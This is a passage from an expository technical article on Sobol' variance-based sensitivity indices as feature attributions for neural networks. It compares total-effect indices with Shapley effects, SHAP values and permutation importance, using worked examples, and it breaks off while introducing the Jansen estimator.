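# Sobol' total-effect indices as feature attribution for neural networks, and where they fail

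## Variance decomposition and the total-effect index

Sobol' indices split the variance of a function's output among its inputs. The Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol' proposed them in 1990, and engineers have long used them on simulation models to learn which uncertain inputs account for most of the variation in the results. The total-effect index is the share of the variance that a given input contributes to, either alone or through interactions with other inputs. A trained neural network is also a function, usually one too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection how its output depends on each input. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore applied the same indices to networks for attribution, which means scoring each input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it matters to the output.

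### Global and local attribution

How much an input matters can mean at least two things. If a bank uses a network to score loan applications, its auditor may want to know which fields on the form most affect scores across all applicants, while a rejected applicant wants to know what most affected her own score. Income could easily be the most important field across all applicants but irrelevant to her score, if her income is average and she defaulted on a loan last year.

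Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, distinguishes local from global sensitivity for mathematical models in general. Local sensitivity is the partial derivative of the output at a particular solution. Global sensitivity considers the function over the whole range of its inputs, so it describes the model rather than any particular solution. Derivatives at one point can be badly misleading about the function as a whole. For example, the function $f = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, which we will use from here on, has derivatives $(1, 0, 0)$ at the origin, which suggests that $X_2$ and $X_3$ have no effect. But at the point $(0, 0, 3)$, its derivative with respect to $X_2$ is 3.

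*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent scheme for classifying explanations of machine-learning models. It is based on the model's output when only some of the features are known and the rest are averaged over. A local explanation uses this averaged prediction for one data point. A global explanation can use its variance over the data (sensitivity) or its prediction error (risk). Sobol' indices measure sensitivity, so they need no correct labels, and an input can score high for changing a network's predictions even if it makes them worse.

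### Building the decomposition

Suppose $f$ is a function of $d$ independent random inputs $X_1, \dots, X_d$ and is square-integrable, meaning that the average of $f^2$ is finite, so the output has finite variance. The ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition writes $f$ as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the inputs. We can understand these terms by imagining someone who guesses the output while learning the inputs a few at a time.

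With no inputs known, the best constant guess, in the sense of least mean squared error, is the average output:

$$f_0 = E[f(X)].$$

Learning $X_i$ alone moves the best guess to $E[f \mid X_i]$, the average output given that value of $X_i$. The size of the move is the main effect of $X_i$:

$$f_i(X_i) = E[f \mid X_i] - f_0.$$

Learning $X_i$ and $X_j$ together moves the guess again, and the two main effects may not account for the whole move. What they leave over is the interaction:

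$$f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) = E[f \mid X_i, X_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0.$$

The same recipe works for every subset $u$ of the inputs. In the recursive form that Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use, the term for $u$ is the average output given the inputs in $u$, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of $u$. Once $u$ contains every input there is nothing left to average over, so the terms add up to $f$ exactly:

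$$f(X) = \sum_{u} f_u(X_u).$$

There are $2^d$ terms, counting the constant, and no remainder. The number of inputs in a term is its interaction order.

The terms are also uncorrelated with one another, and this is what makes the decomposition useful. By construction each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. (Averaging $f_{ij}$ over $X_j$, for instance, leaves $E[f \mid X_i] - f_i - f_0$, which is zero.) Now take two different terms, $f_u$ and $f_v$. At least one input belongs to only one of the two subsets; say it belongs to $u$. Average the product $f_u f_v$ over that input first, holding the others still. The factor $f_v$ does not change and $f_u$ averages to zero, so the product has mean zero. The argument needs independence, because the average over one input has to be the same whatever values the others take. Since the terms do not correlate, their variances simply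 add:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \sigma_u^2, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f_u).$$

For $f = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, let the three inputs be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Given $X_1$, the average output is $X_1$, because the product averages to zero, so $f_1 = X_1$. Given $X_2$ alone, the average is $0 + X_2 \cdot 0 = 0$, so $f_2 = 0$, and $f_3 = 0$ for the same reason. Given both $X_2$ and $X_3$, the average is $X_2 X_3$, and since $f_2$ and $f_3$ are zero, $f_{23} = X_2 X_3$. Only $f_1$ and $f_{23}$ are nonzero among the eight terms. Each has variance 1, so the output variance is 2.

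The same terms also give local attributions. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the pure contribution of a set of features to one prediction is the value of the set's ANOVA term at that point. At the input $(1, 2, 3)$, the output is 7, of which $X_1$ contributes 1 and the interaction 6. At $(3, 0.1, 0.1)$, the output is 3.01, and nearly all of it comes from $X_1$. A global index averages the square of each term over the distribution, so it is the same for both inputs.

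### First-order indices and what they miss

The first-order index of input $i$ is the share of the variance that its main effect explains:

$$S_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

*Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008), a standard textbook, illustrates $S_i$ with a scatterplot of the output against $X_i$ for many random runs, cut into thin vertical slices. $S_i$ is the variance of the average outputs in the slices divided by the variance of the output. The $S_i$ add up to 1 when the function is additive (a sum of functions of one input each) and to less than 1 otherwise.

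In the example, $S = (0.5, 0, 0)$. The first-order indices leave half the variance unattributed, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ have an index of zero even though both affect the output. For any fixed $X_2$, the product $X_2 X_3$ is as often positive as negative, so every slice averages to zero. Saltelli and colleagues give a larger example, a weighted sum of four variables in which both the variables and their weights are uncertain and the variables have mean zero. Plotted against one of the weights, the output forms a cone that stays centred on zero and widens as the weight grows. All four weights have a first-order index of zero, but the largest weight has a total-effect index of 0.578.

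Sobol' gave an example from chemistry. If two inputs are the amounts of two elements, and what matters is a compound containing both, each element's own index may be much smaller than the index of the pair. One could compute an index for every nonempty subset of inputs, but 10 inputs already have 1,023 such subsets. Hoyt and Owen studied a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels, which have more than $10^{236}$ subsets.

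### The total-effect index

The total-effect index collects every term that contains input $i$ into a single number:

$$T_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{u \ni i} \sigma_u^2.$$

In the example, $X_1$ appears only in its main effect, which has variance 1 out of a total of 2, so $T_1 = 1/2$. The interaction between $X_2$ and $X_3$ also has variance 1, and neither variable appears in any other term, so $T_2 = T_3 = 1/2$.

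As a sum over subsets the index looks no easier to obtain than the individual terms. A rearrangement removes the difficulty. Write $X_{-i}$ for all the inputs except $X_i$. Averaging $f$ over $X_i$ wipes out every term that contains $i$ and leaves the rest alone, so $\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid X_{-i}])$ is the combined variance of the terms without $i$. Total variance always equals the variance of a conditional average plus the average of the conditional variance. The terms that do contain $i$ must therefore make up the second part:

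$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

$T_i$ is the share of the output variance that remains, on average, when every input except $X_i$ is known. In the example, if $X_1$ and $X_3$ are known, the output still varies with $X_2$, with variance $X_3^2$. This averages 1, and the total variance is 2, so $T_2 = 1/2$. The calculation doesn't require any ANOVA terms, so $T_i$ can be estimated by simple sampling, redrawing one input while holding the others fixed.

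In the conditional-variance form, $T_i$ is zero only if the conditional variance is zero essentially everywhere, because a variance is never negative. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that $T_i = 0$ is necessary and sufficient for an input to have no influence, so such an input can safely be ignored. $S_i = 0$ is necessary but not sufficient, since $S_2 = 0$ even though $X_2$ affects the output.

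Estimated indices are seldom exactly zero, so a user needs to know how much error comes from fixing an input whose index is small. Suppose we fix the input at some value $z$ and measure the mean squared error of the resulting function as a fraction of the output variance. Sobol' proved that this error is at least $T_i$ for every $z$, and that if $z$ is drawn at random from the input's distribution, the error is below $3T_i$ with probability at least one half. Fixing an input with $T_i = 0.01$ at a random value therefore has at least an even chance of giving an error below 3% of the variance. By contrast, fixing $X_3$ in the example at $z$ gives an error of $(1 + z^2)/2$. Even the best choice, $z = 0$, gives an error of half the variance. At $z = 2$ the error is 2.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring all the inputs and always predicting the average.

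The $T_i$ do not usually add up to 1, because an interaction counts in full toward each input in it. What they do add up to is informative in its own right. A term of order $k$ enters exactly $k$ of the total-effect indices, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^d T_i = \sum_u |u| \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $|u|$ is the number of inputs in $u$. The right-hand side is the average interaction order, weighted by variance, and statisticians call it the mean dimension. In the example half the variance has order 1 and half has order 2, which gives 1.5, and the three total-effect indices of 0.5 sum to the same figure. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function. It reaches $d$, the highest possible value, when all the variance lies in a single interaction of all $d$ inputs, as with a product of independent factors that each have mean zero. For the digit-reading network, 784 total-effect indices and one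 variance are enough to compute it.

### Where the indices came from

The decomposition is much older than its use in sensitivity analysis. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 to study a class of statistics that average over subsets of a sample, and Sobol' arrived at it in 1969 while working on numerical integration. By 1973, chemists led by R. I. Cukier were apportioning the variance of model outputs with a Fourier-based method that was effective but, according to Saltelli and colleagues, awkward to program. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990), which appeared in English in 1993, gave the general version. It combined a theorem on the decomposition with a random-sampling algorithm for estimating the sensitivity of a function to any group of its variables. In 2001, Sobol' described the definition of the indices as more or less evident and regarded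 the algorithm as the real advance, since it needed only values of the function.

Homma and Saltelli (1996) introduced the total-effect index in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*. It measures an input's full effect, including its interactions with the other inputs, with a reasonable amount of computation.

Engineers use the indices mainly to screen out inputs that do not matter and to rank the rest. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, mention studies of accident scenarios in nuclear plants, of an aircraft's infrared signature with around 30 inputs, and of a crop model with 13 genetic parameters. They demonstrate the workflow on a small model of a river and a dyke with eight uncertain inputs. They first used a screening method that changes one input at a time from random starting points, which took only 45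 runs of the model. The length and width of the river stretch and the upstream water level had no visible influence, so they fixed those three at their most likely values and ran the more computationally demanding analysis on the other five.

Screening and ranking call for different indices. Saltelli and colleagues recommend $T_i$ for deciding which inputs to fix, for the reason already given. For deciding which single input to measure, they recommend $S_i$, because it is the expected fall in output variance once the true value of that input is known. In the example, measuring $X_1$ cuts the variance from 2 to 1, while measuring $X_2$ alone does not reduce it on average, even though $T_2$ equals $T_1$. Using the total-effect index to choose a measurement would therefore be misleading, as would using the first-order index to choose an input to delete.

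Engineers still routinely use both indices. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) presents them as a way to explain surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) applies first-order indices to neural networks on analog hardware, where programming a parameter more precisely makes the predictions less variable but uses more energy. One of these networks, an image classifier, has about 200,000 such parameters, and the indices help decide which ones to program more precisely. According to the paper, interactions probably play an important role in these networks, and higher-order indices would be a valuable extension. That seems right, because a parameter that acts like $X_2$ in the example would have a first-order index of zero.

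Machine learning developed its own interpretation methods with little reference to sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that many who use the decomposition under the name "functional ANOVA" do not know where it came from. They also think sensitivity analysts have been more careful to define "important" before choosing a measure of it. They observe that in machine learning, the choice of method often determines the definition.

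### What the user has to choose or assume

Sobol' indices require a scalar output, a distribution for the inputs, and independence among those inputs.

The decomposition applies to the variance of a single number, so a classifier with ten classes has ten outputs and ten sets of indices. The indices also depend on the stage at which the output is read. Hoyt and Owen's digit network, which was right on 98.5% of its test images, ends in a softmax, a step that exponentiates the ten raw class scores and rescales them into probabilities. For the raw scores, the mean dimension lay between 1.35 and 1.92, so the pixels acted mostly alone or in very small groups. For the probabilities, with the same weights and with pixel values drawn from those of real images, it ranged from 2.83 to 36.12. Exponentiating introduces interactions because it turns sums of pixel effects into products.

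The choice of input distribution can change the ranking even when the function and the output stay the same. In the example, shifting the mean of $X_3$ from 0 to 1 with everything else fixed gives $X_2$ a main effect, because $X_2$ is then multiplied by 1 on average instead of 0. The output variance rises to 3.

| Mean of $X_3$ | $S_1, S_2, S_3$ | $T_1, T_2, T_3$ | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
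| 0 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 |

Changing the distribution turns a three-way tie into a clear lead for $X_2$. Neither row is the correct one, because they describe different populations. A poor choice of distribution can also make the estimates invalid. When Hoyt and Owen filled the images with random black and white pixels, their estimate of the mean dimension for the probability of the digit 1 was 936, and with random grey pixels it was 4,109, although the true value cannot exceed 784. The network's output for "1" hardly varies on such noise, and every index has the output variance in its denominator. The distribution can also describe random changes to a single image or sentence instead of a data set, in which case the indices give a local attribution for that one prediction.

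Independence is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend for a network. Iooss and Lemaître assume it for the inputs of a simulation, where it is often reasonable, since quantities such as the width of a river and the height of a dyke can vary separately. Saltelli and colleagues say they assume it mainly for practical reasons, because dependent samples are harder to generate and require many more runs. Networks learn from data in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other and words come in phrases. With such inputs, the ANOVA terms are correlated and their variances no longer add up to the total. Hoyt and Owen worked around this by sampling each pixel independently, in their preferred version from the values it takes in real images of one digit. They noted that real images occupy only a tiny part of the space these samples cover, and that a way to avoid the independence assumption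 would be valuable.

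## What a total-effect index says, compared with Shapley values and permutation importance

We assume independent inputs throughout. An input's total-effect index is then the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input. Users of attribution methods often want other information, such as percentages that add up to 100, whether an input raises or lowers the output, or how much it helps the model give correct answers. Shapley values and permutation importance, both more common than Sobol' indices in machine learning, provide some of this information. We can express all of these scores through the ANOVA decomposition and so compare them exactly.

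### Properties of the index

An attribution method should give a score of zero to any input that the model ignores. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the desired properties of attributions for neural networks. Total-effect indices have this property, and they give zero only to inputs that the model ignores, whereas first-order indices can also give zero to an input that the model uses.

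An input with $T_i = 0$ may still affect the model's output on events that have probability zero under the input distribution. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's age only when it is above 100, and an auditor samples ages between 18 and 90. The index for age is then zero, which is correct for the sampled population even though age appears in the model's formula.

If several inputs have an index of zero, a user can delete them all at once, since every term that contains any of them has zero variance. Small indices need more care. Let $T_u$ be the combined variance share of all terms that contain at least one input from a group $u$. Each of these terms counts once in $T_u$ and at least once in the sum of the individual indices, so

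$$T_u \le \sum_{i \in u} T_i.$$

Seven hundred pixels with a total-effect index of 0.001 each could together account for up to 70% of the variance, and they would account for the full 70% if they acted additively.

The index has no sign because it is built from variances. The functions $X_1$ and $-X_1$ give $X_1$ the same index, so the auditor cannot tell from a high index for income whether the model favours rich applicants or poor ones. Some inputs have no overall direction of effect. In $f = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, raising $X_2$ raises the output when $X_3$ is positive and lowers it when $X_3$ is negative.

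Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that total-effect indices do not properly divide importance among the inputs, because they count an interaction once for every input in it. For one of the class probabilities in Hoyt and Owen's digit network, the pixels' indices sum to about 36. If the output is the parity of ten random bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), all ten bits have an index of 1.

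Finally, the index is not linear in the model. Suppose two networks compute $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_2 - X_1$, and both inputs have variance 1. Each network has $T_1 = 0.5$, but their average is $X_2$, for which $T_1 = 0$. An ensemble's indices therefore can't be computed from its members' indices alone. Saha and colleagues accept the same loss of linearity when they choose variance as their measure of uncertainty.

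### Shapley effects

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed a way to divide the variance so that the shares do add up to 1. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its members. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, treat the inputs as the team and let the value of any subset $u$ be the variance it explains:

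$$\mathrm{val}(u) = \mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid X_u]).$$

An input's Shapley effect, $Sh_i$, is the average increase in explained variance when that input is revealed, divided by the total variance. The average is taken over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time.

In the running example, adding $X_1$ raises the explained variance by 1 at any point in the order. Adding $X_2$ raises it by 1 if $X_3$ is already included, and by 0 otherwise, because $X_2$ alone does not help to predict the product. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average contribution of $X_2$ is 1/2, as is that of $X_3$. Dividing by the total variance of 2 gives Shapley effects of $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$.

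The same reasoning gives a general formula. The explained variance $\mathrm{val}(u)$ is the sum of $\sigma_v^2$ over all nonempty subsets $v$ of $u$, so the variance of a term enters when the last of its inputs arrives. In a random order, each input in the term is equally likely to be last. The inputs therefore share the term equally:

$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

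The first-order index includes only the main effect of input $i$, whereas the total-effect index counts every term that contains $i$ in full. The Shapley effect counts the main effect in full and a fraction of each interaction, which means that

$$S_i \le Sh_i \le T_i.$$

If the function has no interactions beyond pairs, the Shapley effect $Sh_i$ is halfway between $S_i$ and $T_i$. With larger interactions it is below the midpoint, because each input in a ten-way interaction is assigned only a tenth of that interaction's variance. Knowing $S_i$ and $T_i$ is therefore not enough to determine $Sh_i$. If $T_i - S_i = 0.5$, the Shapley effect exceeds $S_i$ by 0.25 when the gap comes from pairs and by only 0.05 when it comes from an interaction of ten inputs.

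Owen and Prieur list four properties that single out the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the whole team.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same value to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds any value gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if we add two value functions, the scores add too.

Without the division by $\sigma^2$, the total-effect index is $\mathrm{val}$ of all the inputs minus $\mathrm{val}$ of all the inputs except $i$. It satisfies symmetry, the dummy property and additivity, but not efficiency. Additivity here applies to value functions, not models, so it does not conflict with the ensemble example. When inputs are independent, the Shapley effect, like the total-effect index, is zero if and only if the model ignores the input, because a sum of nonnegative fractions is zero only if every term is zero. When inputs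 are dependent, an input that the model ignores can have a positive Shapley effect.

The two scores can rank inputs differently. For $f = 3X_1 + 4X_2X_3$, again with means of 0 and variances of 1, the main effect of $X_1$ has variance 9 and the interaction has variance 16, out of a total of 25.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
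| Total-effect index | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 |

If we could observe all the inputs except one, the most variance would be left unexplained when the missing input was $X_2$, at 64%. But $X_1$ would receive the largest share if we divided the variance among the three. Both rankings are right because they measure different quantities.

Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, argues for dividing interaction effects among the inputs involved when the question is whether a decision depends too much on sensitive characteristics. He cites Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of a discrimination suit by Black women, which failed because the employer had hired white women. Looking at sex and race separately can hide discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two. As an extreme case, suppose a score is the product of two independent characteristics, each coded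 as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Both first-order indices are 0, both Shapley effects are 0.5 and both total-effect indices are 1. An auditor would notice the dependence from either the Shapley effects or the total-effect indices. An upper limit on $T_i$ is stricter than the same limit on $Sh_i$, since it also limits $Sh_i$.

Shapley effects are usually much harder to compute than $T_i$. Their definition uses the variance explained by each of the $2^d - 1$ nonempty subsets of the inputs, while $T_i$ needs only two of these variances. Some models have a structure that makes the calculation easier, but general neural networks don't. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives an exact method for one family of statistical models, with a running time that grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

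### SHAP values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is easy to confuse with Shapley effects. Both use Shapley's formula, but SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs, while Shapley effects divide the variance over all predictions. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, trace this difference to the value function. In SHAP, the value of a subset of inputs is the average output when those inputs are fixed at their values in the case being explained, minus the overall average output.

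With independent inputs, SHAP again splits each ANOVA term at that point equally among the inputs it involves. For $X_1 + X_2 X_3$, the output at $(1, 2, 3)$ is 7 and the SHAP values are 1, 3 and 3. At $(1, 2, -3)$, the output is $-5$ and the SHAP values are 1, $-3$ and $-3$. SHAP values can be positive or negative, vary from case to case, and add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

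*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes averaging absolute SHAP values over a data set as a common way to get a global importance score. This score is not the Shapley effect. If the inputs in the running example have normal distributions, the averages are about 0.80 for $X_1$ and 0.32 for each of the others. $X_1$ is then 2.5 times as important as $X_2$, compared with twice as important by Shapley effects and equally important by total-effect indices. Averaging the squared SHAP values doesn't give Shapley effects either. Those averages are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5 instead of the output variance of 2, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ each get half of the interaction, and squaring that half leaves a quarter.

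Borgonovo and colleagues describe a score for individual cases that averages to the Shapley effects. It applies Shapley's formula to the squared value function, so it shows where in the data an input matters but loses the sign of its effect. They tested several such scores on 986 medical insurance premiums, using a small neural network that predicted each premium from ten features of the policyholder and explained 80% of the variance in the test data. SHAP-like values, which compared each policyholder with an average one, showed that age lowered the premium for people under 30 and raised it for people over 50. The squared scores also showed that age strongly affected young people's premiums, but not whether it raised or lowered them.

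Age ranked first overall in Shapley effects estimated directly from the data, but among policyholders aged 30 to 40, the most important feature was having had a transplant. Part of this change is expected, because a ten-year age range removes most of the variation in age. A global score describes the population the analyst chose, so a 35-year-old policyholder may learn little from it about her own premium.

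### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's average loss on labelled test data rises when we randomly shuffle the values of one input, column $i$. Shuffling keeps the same values in the column but removes any information they carry about the correct answers. Leo Breiman proposed the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any model.

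Permutation importance needs labels, unlike a variance-based index, but it is proportional to the total-effect index under three conditions: the loss is squared error, the inputs are independent, and the model $f$ equals the true regression function, which is the average of the correct answer $Y$ given the inputs. We can then write $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero whatever the inputs are.

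Before shuffling, the expected loss is just the variance of the noise. Let $X'$ be the input vector with $X_i$ replaced by an independent draw. The error on the shuffled input is

$$Y - f(X') = \varepsilon + f(X) - f(X').$$

When we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The expected loss therefore rises by $E[(f(X) - f(X'))^2]$. Now hold all the other inputs fixed. Since $X_i$ is independent of them, $f(X)$ and $f(X')$ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Averaging over the other inputs gives

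$$\text{rise in loss} = 2\,E[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid X_{-i})] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\,T_i.$$

In the running example, shuffling any of the three inputs raises the loss by $2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 2$.

The factor of 2 appears because shuffling $X_i$ both removes its information and adds error. If we removed $X_i$ and used the best prediction from the remaining inputs, the loss would rise by only $\mathrm{Var}(f)\,T_i$. Cho and Joseph note that the leave-one-covariate-out method, which compares models with and without the input, measures this increase. Shuffling makes the model use a value of $X_i$ unrelated to the case, which adds a second error of the same size.

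Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved that the permutation importance of random forests approaches this limit as the training data grow, provided the inputs are independent and the trees learn the true function. They found that software packages use different versions of the method, one of which lacks the factor of 2. That version shuffles the column separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error, so the random values largely cancel out. The factor doesn't change a ranking, but it matters when comparing scores from two packages.

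The condition that the model equals the true regression function is a demanding one for a trained network. We can see what happens without it by repeating the derivation for a true function $m$ that differs from $f$. With squared loss and independent inputs, the rise becomes

$$\text{rise in loss} = 2 \sum_{u \ni i} \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, m_u),$$

where $f_u$ and $m_u$ are the ANOVA terms of the model and of the true function. Permutation importance therefore gives credit only for the parts of the model that match the truth, while the total-effect index counts everything the model does.

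Suppose the target is $X_1$ but an overfitted network computes $X_1 + 0.5X_4$, where $X_4$ is irrelevant to the target and the two inputs are independent with variance 1. The total-effect index of $X_4$ is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. Its permutation importance is zero, because $X_4$ adds the same expected error before and after shuffling. An auditor checking whether the network uses a forbidden input would miss $X_4$ if they relied on permutation importance. The index of 0.2 would mislead someone deciding whether to keep collecting $X_4$, because $X_4$ doesn't help predict the target.

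Permutation importance can be negative. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives the example of a model that gets a relationship backwards. If the correct answer is $-X_1$ and the model predicts $X_1$, the expected squared error is 4. Shuffling $X_1$ reduces it to 2, while the total-effect index of $X_1$ is 1.

Fisher and colleagues report the loss after shuffling as a multiple of the original loss, not as a difference, so the score depends on the noise in the labels. In the running example, shuffling raises a correct model's loss from 1 to 3 if the noise has variance 1, and from 0.1 to 2.1 if it has variance 0.1. The ratio rises from 3 to 21 even though the model and its total-effect indices are the same.

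### Arguments for and against the index

The best reason to call the total-effect index principled is that its definition leaves little room for arbitrary choices. Once the user has chosen an output and a product distribution, the ANOVA decomposition is unique, and each index has a meaning one can check by experiment. For example, the user can safely delete an input whose index is zero. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls the index an appealing measure of an input's total importance when the inputs are independent. Its assumptions are also explicit, which is an advantage over scores that users compute first and interpret afterwards. But the user must still decide which distribution to use, and changing it can change the ranking of the inputs.

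Critics object that the index counts interactions more than once. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* shows by example that first-order and total effects, even together, can fail to measure sensitivity properly when inputs interact, and recommends Shapley effects instead. This objection is decisive if the user wants to divide the variance, but has much less force if the user wants to know what depends on each input. Removing either $X_2$ or $X_3$ eliminates the whole interaction $X_2X_3$, so both should get full credit for it, and halving that credit would understate the loss.

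Shapley effects add up to 1, which makes them easy to read as percentages, but a share of 25% does not mean that removing the input would reduce the variance by 25%. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen which show that Shapley's axioms do not by themselves make a score suitable for selecting inputs. Users who want to select inputs need a value function suited to that purpose.

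A more serious objection to the total-effect index is that it measures importance only by variance. Suppose one input moves the output by about 0.32 up or down every time, while another adds 10 in one case out of a thousand and nothing otherwise. If the two effects add, each input accounts for about half the variance, but an engineer worried about rare failures is unlikely to consider them equally important. Shapley effects have the same problem because they divide the same variance. Borgonovo and colleagues discuss alternatives that compare the whole distribution of the output, which would distinguish the two inputs but lack the simple ANOVA formula.

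The index's lack of direction is easier to remedy. A user can plot the average output against the input or look at SHAP values for individual cases, and a signed variant of the total-effect index exists for images. But a single sign can't describe an input like $X_2$, whose effect reverses depending on the value of another input.

### Pure, partial and full effects

The framework of Fumagalli and colleagues makes these scores comparable. It uses a game, which assigns a value to every subset of inputs, to measure how much a given input adds. The pure effect is what the input adds when no other input is known. The full effect is what it adds when all the others are known. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages what the input adds over subsets of the other inputs. With independent inputs, the three effects differ only in how they weight the interactions. Their values in the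 running example are as follows.

| Effect | Weight on an interaction of $k$ inputs | Shares of the variance | Parts of the output 7 at $(1, 2, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | First-order index: 0.50, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Partial | $1/k$ | Shapley effect: 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | SHAP value: 1, 3, 3 |
| Full | 1 | Total-effect index: 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 6, 6 |

A third game uses the model's expected loss. Its partial effect is SAGE (Shapley additive global explanations), which divides a model's predictive performance among its inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues classify permutation importance as its full effect. The match is not exact, because the game averages the predictions before computing the loss and permutation importance does not. With squared loss and independent inputs, permutation importance exceeds the full effect by $\mathrm{Var}(f)\,T_i$. If the model also equals the true regression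 function, permutation importance is exactly twice the full effect. The two games' values then differ only by a constant, so SAGE gives the Shapley effects multiplied by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$. For an imperfect model, the two games can disagree. In the overfitted network above, the full effect of $X_4$ is 0.25 in the variance game but $-0.25$ in the loss game, because averaging over $X_4$ would improve the predictions.

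Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that users choose a method by answering four questions:

- Do they want to explain one prediction or the model as a whole?
- Are they interested in single inputs, groups or interactions?
- How should the method replace the inputs that it treats as unknown?
- How much should interactions count?

With independent inputs the third question matters less, because drawing the unknown inputs from their overall distribution is the same as drawing them from their distribution given the known ones. The fourth question distinguishes the total-effect index from the alternatives. The full effect is the right measure for deleting inputs, since it measures what is lost by deleting them. The partial effect is the right one for dividing the variance, and the pure effect for choosing a single input to measure first.

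Bénard and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a small set of inputs that predicts well from ranking all the influential inputs for interpretation. They consider the total-effect index suitable for both when the inputs are independent. But its suitability for ranking depends on what the ranking is for, as the reversal in $3X_1 + 4X_2X_3$ shows.

The choice between pure and full effects can matter a great deal. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. A user who looked only at pure effects would have dismissed income, although the inputs are not independent, so the figures are not exact variance shares. They also examined a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was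 bad, but the movie enjoyable." The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it lowered the predicted sentiment on its own, and a positive full effect because it raised the sentiment in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable."

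## Estimating the indices and what it costs

For most networks, nobody can work out the conditional variances in the formula for $T_i$ by hand, so users estimate them by running the model on random inputs. Compute is usually measured in model evaluations, each of which is one run of the model on one input. The number of evaluations needed grows with the number of features to score and the accuracy the user wants.

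### Redrawing one input at a time

The standard scheme starts with two independent matrices of random inputs, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is a complete input to the model, drawn from the product distribution. For each input $i$, the user builds a hybrid matrix $A_B^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$, so each row differs from the same row of $A$ only in input $i$.

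The Jansen estimator, which dates from 1999, averages the squared change in output between the two:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f)} \sum_{v=1}^{N} \left( f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v \right)^2,$$

where $f(A)_v$ is the output for row $v$ of $A$. The 2 has the same origin as the factor of 2 in permutation importance.

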